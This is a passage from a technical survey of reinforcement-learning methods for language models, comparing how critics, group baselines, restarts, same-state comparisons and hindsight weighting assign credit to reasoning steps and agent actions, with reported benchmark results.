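Sullivan and Koller consider it a flaw that an opening shared by three responses counts three times in the loss. Their variant, λ-GRPO (unrelated to GRPO-λ), divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share it. They tested it in a toy maze with 16 paths, where the best path started with the same turn as seven bad ones. In one setting, GRPO didn't settle on the best path in any of five runs, while λ-GRPO took it 75 per cent of the time at the end of training.

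Some openings are counted more often because the policy is more likely to produce them, and the policy gradient requires that weighting, so the multiple counting is not really a defect of groups. In the maze, the first turn towards the best path led to an average reward of −0.75 under random play, compared with +0.7 for the other turn. An exact policy gradient would also have started by making the turn towards the best path less likely. Dividing by the count changes the objective in favour of rare openings, which can help exploration. On five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO had a higher average than GRPO in three of four comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.4 points. The largest gain came in a comparison where GRPO training had made the model worse.

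### Sampling new continuations from each step

A language model can resume from any point in its own output, since the prompt and the text so far are enough to continue. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace the critic with sampling. They divide a response into reasoning steps and have the current policy write $K = 9$ new continuations from the start of each step. With $R^{(k)}$ as the reward of continuation $k$, the estimated value of a starting point $s$ and the advantage of the step from $s$ to $s'$ are

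$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}, \qquad \hat A = \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

For the last step, the observed reward replaces $\hat V(s')$. Every token in a step gets the same advantage. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them.

This is the $\lambda = 0$ calculation from the table without the usual bias, because the mean of fresh samples is correct on average from any starting point. The estimate is still noisy, but for the good idea, nine continuations from each side would give +0.55 with a standard error of about 0.2, so the sign would be right almost every time.

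In one response that Kazemnejad and colleagues reproduce, the policy finds the vertex of a parabola. The two steps that complete the square have advantages of +0.2 and +0.5, and the other six steps have zero. In another, the policy looks for $f(4)$ when it needs the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, and that step gets −0.6. In a third, two routine steps in adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4, although neither is a mistake or an insight. One estimate that was too low by chance would produce this pattern, because the estimate at the end of the first step is also the estimate at the start of the second, so it would lower the first step's advantage and raise the second's.

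For a response with ten equal steps, sampling nine continuations from the start of each step means the method generates about 50 times the length of the response. Training slowed by less than this, because generation ran in large parallel batches and there was no critic to train. A training step took 583 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 312 for PPO, and 380 seconds for one with 1.1 billion, compared with 80 for PPO.

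But VinePPO needed fewer steps. On MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller one. It also outperformed GRPO and RLOO on MATH and GSM8K. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy each time and shortened total training time, even though each step took longer.

These responses had at most 1,024 tokens. Longer responses have more steps and longer continuations from each, so with a fixed step size, the number of extra tokens generated grows with the square of the length. A response of 20,000 tokens would need about 400 times as many extra tokens as one of 1,000. On an unverifiable task, a judge would also have to score every continuation, which means 90 extra judgments for a ten-step response.

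Sampling a different continuation is also harder with agents because, as Zhang points out, feeding a text history back into a model does not restore the external environment. If an agent has already sent a message or changed a database, sampling an alternative requires a copy of the environment from before that action.

### How accurate was the critic?

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked the critic's predictions directly. They estimated the true chance of success at each reasoning step from 256 continuations and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 of that estimate. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65 per cent during training. VinePPO's estimates, each based on nine samples, were accurate for 70 to 90 per cent of steps throughout. Estimates from so few samples can be that accurate only if most steps have a chance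 of success close to 0 or 1.

A second test measured how often each method picked the best of five possible next steps from the same point. The critic did about as well as chance for most of training, while VinePPO was far more reliable. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorisation for early steps, which resemble the training data, but later steps are more varied.

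The same critics scored well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of variation that the predictions account for. Their scores were between 0.7 and 0.9. Both findings can be true because most of the variation may come from differences between prompts. Suppose success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.35, and between possible next steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. A critic whose predictions reflected only the difficulty of each prompt would have an explained variance of 0.92, but would do no better than chance at choosing between next steps. It would be a good baseline at $\lambda = 1$, but it would be useless for bootstrapping.

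This fits the PPO settings of Kazemnejad and colleagues, who searched $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best. The critic in their comparison therefore served only as a baseline. VinePPO had more accurate values and also bootstrapped from them, so its lead over PPO reflects both changes. The measurements also predate the trained critics of 2026 and recipes such as VC-PPO, which train the critic before the policy.

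### Restarting from a chosen step

Sampling from every step uses many samples on steps that have little effect on the outcome. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead sample from a single point and train the policy on the results. For each prompt, they generate four ordinary responses and find one further response that failed. They then return to a step in the failed response and sample four new endings from there. Each set of four has its own group average and standard deviation. The new endings update only the tokens after the restart, so the shared beginning gets neither credit nor blame from them.

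In the three-step example, restarting after the good idea would produce endings with an average reward of about 0.8. Before division by the standard deviation, an ending with the slip would then have an advantage of about −0.8 instead of −0.25, and the good idea would receive none of that negative advantage. Every token within an ending still gets the same credit. The method amounts to a group baseline with a later starting point, so it corresponds to the critic at $\lambda = 1$.

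Samanta and colleagues compare two ways of choosing where to restart a response. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) has the policy find the first error in its own failed response and restarts just before it. They trained models with 14 and 7 billion parameters on 400 olympiad problems, using roughly as much compute as eight responses per prompt. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with the larger model and six of ten with the smaller one. RRPO did about as well as GRPO, so the benefit of restarting apparently depended on the choice of step.

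However, the larger model improved most on subjects it had not trained on. On olympiad problems like those in the training set, it scored 26.0 per cent before training, 25.0 after GRPO and 25.5 after SRPO. On physics questions, for example, it scored 45.5 per cent after SRPO and 26.9 after GRPO, but results varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for SRPO. Better credit for mathematical steps should raise mathematics scores first, so some of the gain may have another cause, such as a change in how the model formats its answers.

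The evidence from programming is clearer. On 383 problems, with separate software tests for training and evaluation, SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO. Samanta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to locate the errors. About half of SRPO's restarts came at or before the first error. At least one of the four new endings solved the problem in 28.7 per cent of those cases, compared with 16.3 per cent when the restart came too late and left the error in place.

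With right-or-wrong rewards, four failed endings would produce no update. The programming reward avoided this problem because it was the fraction of tests passed. SRPO also needs a task with recognisable steps and a way to tell which responses failed. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether it can be extended to unverifiable tasks.

Their theory gives an upper estimate of what good restarts could achieve. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen point in a response allows a substantial improvement. With a perfect detector of such points, the guaranteed improvement per update is multiplied by $1/p$ and the number of samples needed is multiplied by $p^2$. At $p = 0.1$, the guaranteed improvement is ten times as large and requires 1 per cent of the samples. These figures compare mathematical guarantees for an idealised algorithm, and a policy that misplaces half its restarts will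 gain less.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Agents often return to the same web page or room, which allows step-level comparisons without extra sampling. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduce a method called GiGPO that exploits this. It runs an agent eight times on the same task and collects all the actions that the agent took from each identical environment state. For an action at step $t$ of a run that lasts $T$ steps, it computes the discounted return

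$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The step-level advantage is the action's return minus the average return of all actions from that state, with an optional division by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds this to the usual advantage for the whole run.

Feng and colleagues illustrate it with WebShop, a simulated online shop. From a page of search results, an agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another run, it moves from the same results to the next page and never finds the item. If the purchase comes one step after opening the right item and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, the returns are 0.86 for opening the wrong item, 0.95 for opening the right one and 0 for moving to the next page. Subtracting their average gives advantages of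 +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60.

The ranking is correct, but the wrong item still gets a positive advantage because the agent later recovered, and a good action in a run that later fails gets a negative one. GiGPO compares observed outcomes with a baseline for the current state, so in the table it belongs with the critic at $\lambda = 1$. Its sampled baseline reduces noise, but credit still depends on later events.

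Grouping the states and computing the advantages for this baseline took only 0.54 seconds of a training iteration of about 363 seconds. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, GiGPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8 per cent to 86.7 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 77.6 to 90.8 with a 7-billion-parameter model. On WebShop, the best version of GiGPO raised it from 56.8 to 67.4 with the smaller model and from 66.1 to 75.2 with the larger one. The success rates are averages of three runs.

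More than 65 per cent of the states in ALFWorld occurred more than once. Early in training, many repetitions came from loops and invalid actions. Later, most states occurred six to eight times, about once per run, because the agent had settled into a routine. If all eight runs take the same action from a state, their returns differ only because of what happens afterwards, so comparing them provides no information about the action.

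Agents can also reach the same page with different histories, and one that has already checked three items is in a better position than one that has just arrived. Zhang notes that comparing recorded actions identifies their effects only if, given the recorded state, nothing else influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. In essays and long reasoning, the exact state almost never recurs after the first few words, so GiGPO loses its step-level term and reduces to ordinary GRPO.

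### Judging an action in hindsight

Another approach uses the outcome to reassess the actions that preceded it. By Bayes' rule, for an action $a$ in a state $s$,

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid s)}$$

If an action seems more likely once the outcome is known, it made that outcome more likely. For the good idea in the three-step example, the ratio is 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 for success and 0.2/0.75 = 0.27 for failure. The exact ratio would therefore show that the idea was good even when the response failed.

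*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) approximates this ratio for agents. After a run ends, the policy scores each action it took twice, once with the final observation added to the prompt and once without it. The score is a type of average probability per token, so long actions are not at a disadvantage. The method divides the ratio of the two scores by its average for the run, limits extreme values, and multiplies the discounted return by the result. It then uses the weighted returns in a same-state comparison like GiGPO's.

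If failure earns a reward of 0, though, every weighted return in a failed run is zero, whatever the ratios, so RELACE cannot credit a good action in a failed run. It mainly redistributes credit among the actions of successful runs. It also discards negative step-level advantages in successful runs, which protects useful actions from noise but leaves wasted ones uncorrected. The policy's score with the outcome in its prompt is only a rough substitute for the true probability. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as a measure of relevance and do not claim that the weights show what caused the outcome.

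RELACE generates no extra text, but the policy has to process each action again with a longer prompt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE reached 96.35 per cent on ALFWorld and 79.43 per cent on WebShop, compared with 90.88 and 73.83 for GiGPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 97.66 and 82.29, compared with 94.27 and 78.38. However, Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the GiGPO figures from another paper. In their own test on WebShop, weighting by the hindsight score alone gave 75.78 per cent, which suggests that dividing by the original score helps.

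### How much does step-level credit add?

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whole-run and step-level advantages separately under one training procedure. Its method, GACA, averages the two with a weight that varies from step to step. The step-level advantage gets more weight when the agent's output at that step was more surprising under the policy, relative to the rest of the run. Its weight is 0.75 at a step of average surprise and 1 at a step at least twice as surprising. GACA uses probabilities that the policy update already requires, so it adds only 0.09 seconds to an iteration of 372 seconds.

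On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the whole-run advantage alone reached 85.94 per cent and the step-level advantage alone reached 84.60. An equal mixture of the two, which is close to GiGPO apart from its scale, reached 93.05, and GACA reached 96.88. Assigning GACA's weights to random steps within each run lowered GACA's result to 88.54.

| ALFWorld, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Whole run only | With same-state comparison | New method |
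|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 86.7% | – |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 77.9% | 90.9% | RELACE, 96.4% |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 85.9% | 93.1% | GACA, 96.9% |

The algorithm in the first column is essentially the same in every row, yet its results differ by 13 points. Training setup matters about as much as the method, so comparisons between rows mean little. Within each row, same-state comparison adds between 7 and 14 points. The gain is smallest in the GACA experiments, which ran for 300 updates and reported the best checkpoint, so part of the benefit may be faster learning rather than better final performance.

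The case for adjusting the mixture at each step is weaker. GACA leads the equal mixture by about five of the 128 test tasks, each result comes from a single training run, and the best checkpoint was chosen using the same tasks.

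## How do critics and groups compare in recent experiments?

Critics performed better in 2026 experiments than in most earlier ones. Several teams trained language models with a critic and one response per prompt, and matched or beat group methods that sampled 8 or 16 responses per prompt. But most of these experiments gave each method the same number of responses even though the critic used extra hardware, and most tried only one batch size, and both choices affect the result.

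### Critics help most in small batches

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size, the number of responses used for each policy update, across more than 1,200 training runs. Of these, 96 used language models and the rest used simulated control tasks. PPO and GRPO started from the same model, optimised the same objective and received the same number of responses, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages. GRPO sampled up to 16 responses per prompt, while PPO sampled one.

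Their explanation concerns the direction of the update. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true policy gradient, so that 1 means perfect alignment. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the update from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average update. With a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is about

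$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. A critic typically lowers $\nu$ because its baseline changes from token to token. If the algorithm also bootstraps from inaccurate predictions, $c$ falls.

Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 400$, and a group baseline gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 128 responses, the expected cosine is 0.44 for the critic and 0.34 for the group. With 8,192 responses, it is 0.88 for the critic and 0.94 for the group. The two methods have the same expected cosine at about 2,160 responses.

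The noise also grows with the length of the task. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 for runs of five actions to 4,032 for runs of 200. On the longest runs, PPO with light bootstrapping was still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 runs per update. PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored almost the same as PPO with light bootstrapping in all the control tasks, so nearly all of the critic's benefit there came from a better baseline.

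For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with 4 to 4,096 responses per update. PPO used VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5; a smaller $\alpha$ means more bootstrapping. With 4 or 16 responses per update, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points, averaged over five benchmarks. With 4,096, GRPO beat PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ and tied with the other two versions. PPO's lead at 4 and 16 responses has little practical importance, because ordinary training uses much larger batches and GRPO's groups had only two and four responses, respectively, at those sizes.

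The agent experiments included more realistic batch sizes. Qwen3.5-4B learned to complete tasks in a command-line terminal, with up to 64 turns per attempt. Both PPO versions beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 and 512 attempts per update, but all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the error bars reflect only repeated testing of the finished model.

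The smaller batches also used less compute. PPO with 128 runs per update scored as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The critic had trained on 16,000 runs before the policy began to learn. Adding all the compute for another 16,000 runs would bring PPO's total to about 148 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 runs per update, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18 to 29 per cent less compute, because the critic no longer reduced the number of runs needed.

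Generation took about 80 per cent of GRPO's GPU-hours in the terminal tasks. *PEARL* (2026) measured a similar share for Qwen3-8B on software engineering tasks, where generation and tool use took 81.8 per cent of the running time even with four times as many GPUs as training. For such agents, experiments that match only the number of responses therefore roughly match computation too. The match is less close for short answers, where training the critic makes up more of the total.

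### A more stable recipe

Qi and colleagues investigated why critics often fail, and combined their remedies in a method called Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). They began with 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already sometimes solve. A working algorithm should learn these problems almost perfectly, so they could attribute any failure to the algorithm. They then changed one component at a time.

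PPO's clipping rule limits the ratio between a token's new and old probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. BPCO instead sets a single limit on the absolute change in probability for all tokens.

The next change was to the critic's output. A critic usually ends in a linear layer that can produce any number, even when every reward is 0 or 1, and in these experiments it did predict values outside that range. BPCO passes the layer's output $z$ through an arctangent:

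$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan z\right)$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, an output of 0 becomes a prediction of 0.5, an output of 1 becomes 0.75, and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. This prevents extreme outputs from producing extreme advantages.

BPCO also trains the critic on the observed final reward, known as a Monte Carlo target, as VC-PPO did. Qi and colleagues found another reason to do this. When they used bootstrapped targets, the critic's explained variance quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable. These targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic could match them without predicting the reward well. Explained variance is therefore informative only when it is measured against observed rewards.

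Finally, BPCO does not normalize advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by the standard deviation. As the policy masters its training problems, the true advantages shrink towards zero and the updates should shrink with them, but normalization prevents this. If the standard deviation falls to 0.02, dividing by it makes every remaining error 50 times as large. Subtracting the average can also reverse an advantage's sign. For example, +0.02 becomes −0.03 in a batch with an average of +0.05.

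Qi and colleagues compared BPCO, using one response per prompt, to Dr. GRPO, using 16. Both methods used the new clipping rule and the same number of responses per step, so Dr. GRPO trained on one sixteenth as many prompts per step. BPCO did better with a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 40,300 problems. The largest models were two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. BPCO scored higher on the 2025 AIME with the post-trained version, and the two methods were about equal with the base version.

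An older critic recipe did worse than BPCO in all of these tests. It used Monte Carlo targets and a length-dependent $\lambda$, but it left the critic's output unbounded and normalized the advantages. When it was used to train the post-trained 30-billion-parameter model, AIME accuracy stopped improving after 100 steps. When Qi and colleagues removed the bound from a successful run of the smaller model, learning slowed and accuracy fell. Restoring normalization hurt only modestly, so the evidence for leaving it out comes mostly from the small training set.

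The comparison with Dr. GRPO does not account for the critic's memory and computation, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who dropped the critic could use those resources to generate more responses, and the experiments do not show which method would then perform better.

### The test with rubric rewards

Qi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on open-ended prompts, using a small language model to grade each response against a rubric. BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached a comparable level. The older critic recipe ended slightly lower. Showing the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

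The judge graded every response separately, so this experiment tests the baseline, not side-by-side judging. BPCO did at least as well throughout, even though it sampled only one response per prompt and so had no others to compare it with. Together with the near-tie between REINFORCE++ and GRPO on chat prompts, this suggests that a group baseline has no special advantage when a judge or reward model scores each response separately.

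The evidence is still limited to one small policy and one small judge. The judge's own rewards are the measure of success, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge would earn the same high reward as one that wrote better answers.

### Critics that can see the answer

The policy has to answer without help, but the critic exists only during training and can receive information that the policy lacks. Venkatraman and colleagues call this a privileged critic. If $z$ is the extra information, the advantage at token $t$ is

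$$A_t = R - V_\phi(s_t, z)$$

The reference answer is one valid choice for $z$. The best possible prediction with extra information is at least as accurate as the best one without it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t,z])^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t])^2\big]$$

An actual critic might fail to use the information, or long extra text might confuse it. Sudoku shows why the information can help. To judge a half-finished grid, an ordinary critic must work out whether a solution still exists, which means solving much of the puzzle. A critic with the completed grid in its prompt only has to check whether the numbers match.

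Where a task has no reference answer, the critic can instead use the other responses in the group and their rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the leave-one-out average is already a simple critic of this kind. It requires no training and ignores the text of all the responses, including the current one. A trained critic could use that text, for instance to detect that the current response makes the same mistake as two others that failed.

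This view also suggests combining the two baselines. TETHER, the second method from Venkatraman and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$ and an ordinary critic's prediction:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i + \rho\,V_\phi(s_t)$$

If the other responses average 0.25, the critic predicts 0.8, and $\rho$ is 0.6, then the baseline is 0.58. Training starts with $\rho = 0$, which is a pure group baseline. After each batch, the algorithm finds the $\rho$ that would have best predicted the rewards, averages it with earlier values, and uses the result for the next batch. A batch's own rewards never affect the $\rho$ used for that batch, so the baseline remains valid.

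Venkatraman and colleagues tested both methods on models with 4 billion parameters. They set $\lambda$ to 1, so the critic served only as a baseline. The table compares each method's reward at the end of training with the group mean's.

| Task | Group size | Plain critic | Privileged critic, and what it saw | TETHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a mixture of short puzzles | 8 | Better | Better, correct answer | Better |
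| CodeIO, predicting a program's input or output | 4 | Slightly worse | Better, other three responses and their rewards | Equal |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Worse | Better, completed grid | Worse |

In another test, on the MiniF2F set of formal proofs, TETHER beat both the group mean and the plain critic. In a separate Reasoning Gym experiment with one response per prompt, the privileged critic again did better than the plain one.

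The plain critic therefore did worse than the group mean on two tasks. Its failure on Sudoku is surprising because the fitted weight $\rho$ ended higher there than on any other task, which means TETHER's critic had become a good predictor. Venkatraman and colleagues trained the critic for only 20 steps before the policy began to learn, and they suspect that poor early updates may have held the policy back for the rest of the run. This is plausible because Yuan and colleagues found with VC-PPO that 100 steps of critic training worked much better than 50. TETHER did better than the plain critic on Sudoku because it relied on the group at first, but it still did worse than the group mean.

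The methods received equal numbers of responses, but the critics used 1.5 to 2 times as many GPUs as the group mean. The group mean ran on two eight-GPU machines for Reasoning Gym, three for CodeIO and four for Sudoku, and the critics needed two more machines each time. The comparison between plain and privileged critics is fairer, because both used the same hardware. All results are training rewards averaged over two or three runs, not scores on a separate test.

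The choice of $\lambda = 1$ may have held the critics back. When Venkatraman and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.999888 in a further experiment on Reasoning Gym, both the plain and the privileged critic did clearly better. With this $\lambda$, the final reward still has a weight of 40 per cent at the first token of an 8,192-token response. Earlier studies that compared $\lambda = 1$ only with 0.95 or 0.99 could not have found this effect.

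Qi and colleagues found that showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning in both of their mathematics experiments. With about 40,300 training problems, it also raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME. With only 1,460 problems, AIME accuracy rose faster but peaked earlier and then declined, which suggests that the policy overfitted its small training set sooner.

### Reasoning critics and small critics

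An ordinary critic scores a partial response in one pass through the network. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that one pass may not allow enough computation. It cites a proof that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot represent the value function of certain decision problems. The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it does not show that predicting success in mathematics is equally hard.

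In one set of experiments, researchers trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, and repeated each training run ten times. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and accuracy varied a great deal between runs.

In Shan and colleagues' method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), the critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning after every segment of about 120 tokens, then scores the response's chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same partial solution correctly. General ability isn't enough for this task. GPT-5, prompted with the same information, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained critic with 8 billion parameters.

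The reasoning critic was also better at choosing between continuations. Given eight possible next segments, it picked the best one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for an ordinary critic and 12.5 per cent for random choice. This ability is still weak, but it addresses the problem that Kazemnejad and colleagues found in earlier critics, which did little better than chance on the same kind of test.

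Shan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt for every method and $\lambda = 1$. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks and the estimated total computation, including the critic's initial training.

| Method | Average accuracy | Training runs | Computation relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0% | 3 | 1 |
| VC-PPO | 50.9% | 3 | 2.1 |
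| GenAC | 51.9% | 1 | 4.5 |

GenAC's lead over GRPO is larger than the variation between GRPO's three runs, which scored 49.5 to 50.2 per cent, but its lead over the best VC-PPO run is only 0.7 points. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have just 30 and 40 problems, and GenAC scored slightly lower than GRPO on AIME 2025. GRPO could have run for about 900 training steps with the compute GenAC used for 200. Shan and colleagues calculate that scoring fewer segments would greatly reduce GenAC's compute, but they did not measure the resulting policy's accuracy.

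Another approach makes the critic smaller. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR 2026), Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues train several small critics on separate sets of prompts. Their method, AsyPPO, removes the advantage where the critics agree and an update would teach the policy little, and it stops encouraging the policy to explore where the critics disagree strongly.

AsyPPO improved on classic PPO by more than 6 per cent with Qwen3-4B-Base and by about 3 per cent with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. The paper also reports better results than GRPO, but the percentages above are gains over PPO, which often does badly on long responses. The finding that ordinary critics barely improve with size supports using smaller ones. If a critic with 0.6 billion parameters predicts about as well as one with 14 billion, there is little reason to use one as large as the policy.

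### Learning before the response is finished

The methods so far all wait for the final reward. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, avoid this on problems where the critic has proved accurate. Their method, Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), takes the beginning $s$ of an earlier response and samples 16 continuations $c_1, \dots, c_{16}$ of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic then scores the point that each continuation has reached, and the advantage is

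$$A_i = V(s, c_i) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} V(s, c_j)$$

This method scores continuations with a critic and takes the baseline from the group. If a continuation finishes the response, its actual reward replaces the critic's score. A full response can have 50,000 tokens, so stopping continuations early saves a lot of generation.

The method uses the critic on a problem only if its average error has recently been below 0.20 on all problems, its last error on that problem was below 0.18, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. Otherwise, all 16 continuations run to the end. It also completes a quarter of the groups on approved problems to check that the critic is still accurate.

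Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems. Another language model graded the proofs from 0 to 7 without a reference solution, so the reward was a judgment rather than a mechanical check. On IMO-ProofBench, which has 60 problems, AC2 scored 20.6 per cent and GRPO 18.5. GRPO took 120 steps to reach its best score, which AC2 passed after 90. AC2 also used 2.5 times less computation for generation.

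That ratio leaves out the computation for the critic, the judge and the policy updates, so the total saving could differ. The best of 16 attempts scored about the same under both methods. AC2 therefore seems to have made good proofs more common without much improving the best proofs the model could produce.

At step 80, the critic's average score for a group differed from the average final reward by about 0.10 in the groups where the method relied on it. Advantages computed from its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with those computed from final rewards, which are also noisy. Training depended on using the critic cautiously. With continuations of 2,000 tokens, the model's score peaked at 16.6 per cent and then fell. In a short test without the check on individual problems, performance declined almost at once.

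Comparison within a group mattered less. In one version, Wen and colleagues sampled a single continuation from each starting point on approved problems and used the critic's prediction at that point as the baseline. This version did about as well as the one with groups. AC2's main drawback is that it must return to the same problems several times to learn where the critic is accurate, which is impractical with a very large training set.

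### Agents and disclosed use in large models

For agents, another reason to use a critic is that training on groups means waiting for the slowest run in each group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, which generates one run per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes. SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update so that the critic keeps up with the changing policy. It also freezes the critic's attention layers because they had made training unstable. When computing advantages, it skips the text that tools return, because the policy did not write it, and connects the end of each action directly to the start of the next.

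SAO also has a stricter clipping rule, which ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it. Hou and colleagues gave GRPO the same rule for a fair comparison. Both methods trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with 128 runs per update. SAO used one run for each of 128 prompts, while GRPO used a group of eight runs for each of 16 prompts.

| Benchmark | GRPO with the new clipping rule | SAO |
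|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0% | 29.8% |

The first four benchmarks test mathematics with a Python tool, and SWE-bench Verified tests repairing real software. In some cases, the clipping rule had a larger effect than the critic. GRPO with ordinary clipping scored only 84.2 per cent on AIME 2025 before its training collapsed at about step 160. The lead on SWE-bench Verified is 14 of 500 tasks.

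SAO's lead depended on the details of critic training. With one critic update per batch, SAO's BeyondAIME score fell to 69.8 per cent, slightly below GRPO's. When Hou and colleagues trained all the critic's parameters, SAO's AIME 2025 score fell to 90.6 per cent, also below GRPO's. The two methods scored about the same for the first 400 steps, so a shorter experiment would have found no difference.

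Replacing the critic with a running average of the last eight rewards for each prompt gave much worse results. The trained model scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2025, about the same as before reinforcement learning. Single-stream Policy Optimization did well with a similar estimate, perhaps because it takes initial samples and discounts old results faster when the policy changes quickly.

Hou and colleagues gave each method the same number of runs but not the same amount of memory. Their batch size of 128 also appears to favour the critic, whose lead had disappeared at 2,048 in the terminal experiments of Wei and colleagues. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up that combines group-relative and critic estimates for coding agents, makes a stricter comparison by giving every method the same accelerators.

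In another experiment, the policy had to write in the style a judge preferred, and that style changed twice during training. SAO adapted faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards over all prompts, because that average still reflected the old preference for a while. The experiment did not include a group method. A group average would not lag either, because it uses only current responses, but a live service usually gets feedback on only one response per prompt.

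The Chinese developer Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2 for agent tasks, according to Hou and colleagues. GLM-5.2 is an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, so critic training is practical at that scale. But the comparison with GRPO used a model with 30 billion parameters, so it does not show that the critic was the better choice for GLM-5.2. Other recent critic methods have been tested at smaller scale. *TPPO* (2026), for example, reports results for models of up to 9 billion parameters on tasks with verifiable answers.

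This disclosure is unusually specific, but it does not show what most developers do. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1. Researchers at Mistral AI worked on privileged critics and a researcher at Tencent worked on BPCO, but a company's research paper does not establish how the company trains its products.

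## Why might comparing samples help when answers cannot be verified?

The experiments so far give group baselines no special advantage when a judge or reward model scores each response separately. Many researchers nevertheless expect comparisons between samples to help most on unverifiable tasks. Their argument has three premises:

1. A reward model trained on preferences learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt.
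2. Judges compare responses more reliably than they score them.
3. Pointwise scores bunch together as training proceeds, until noise hides the real differences.

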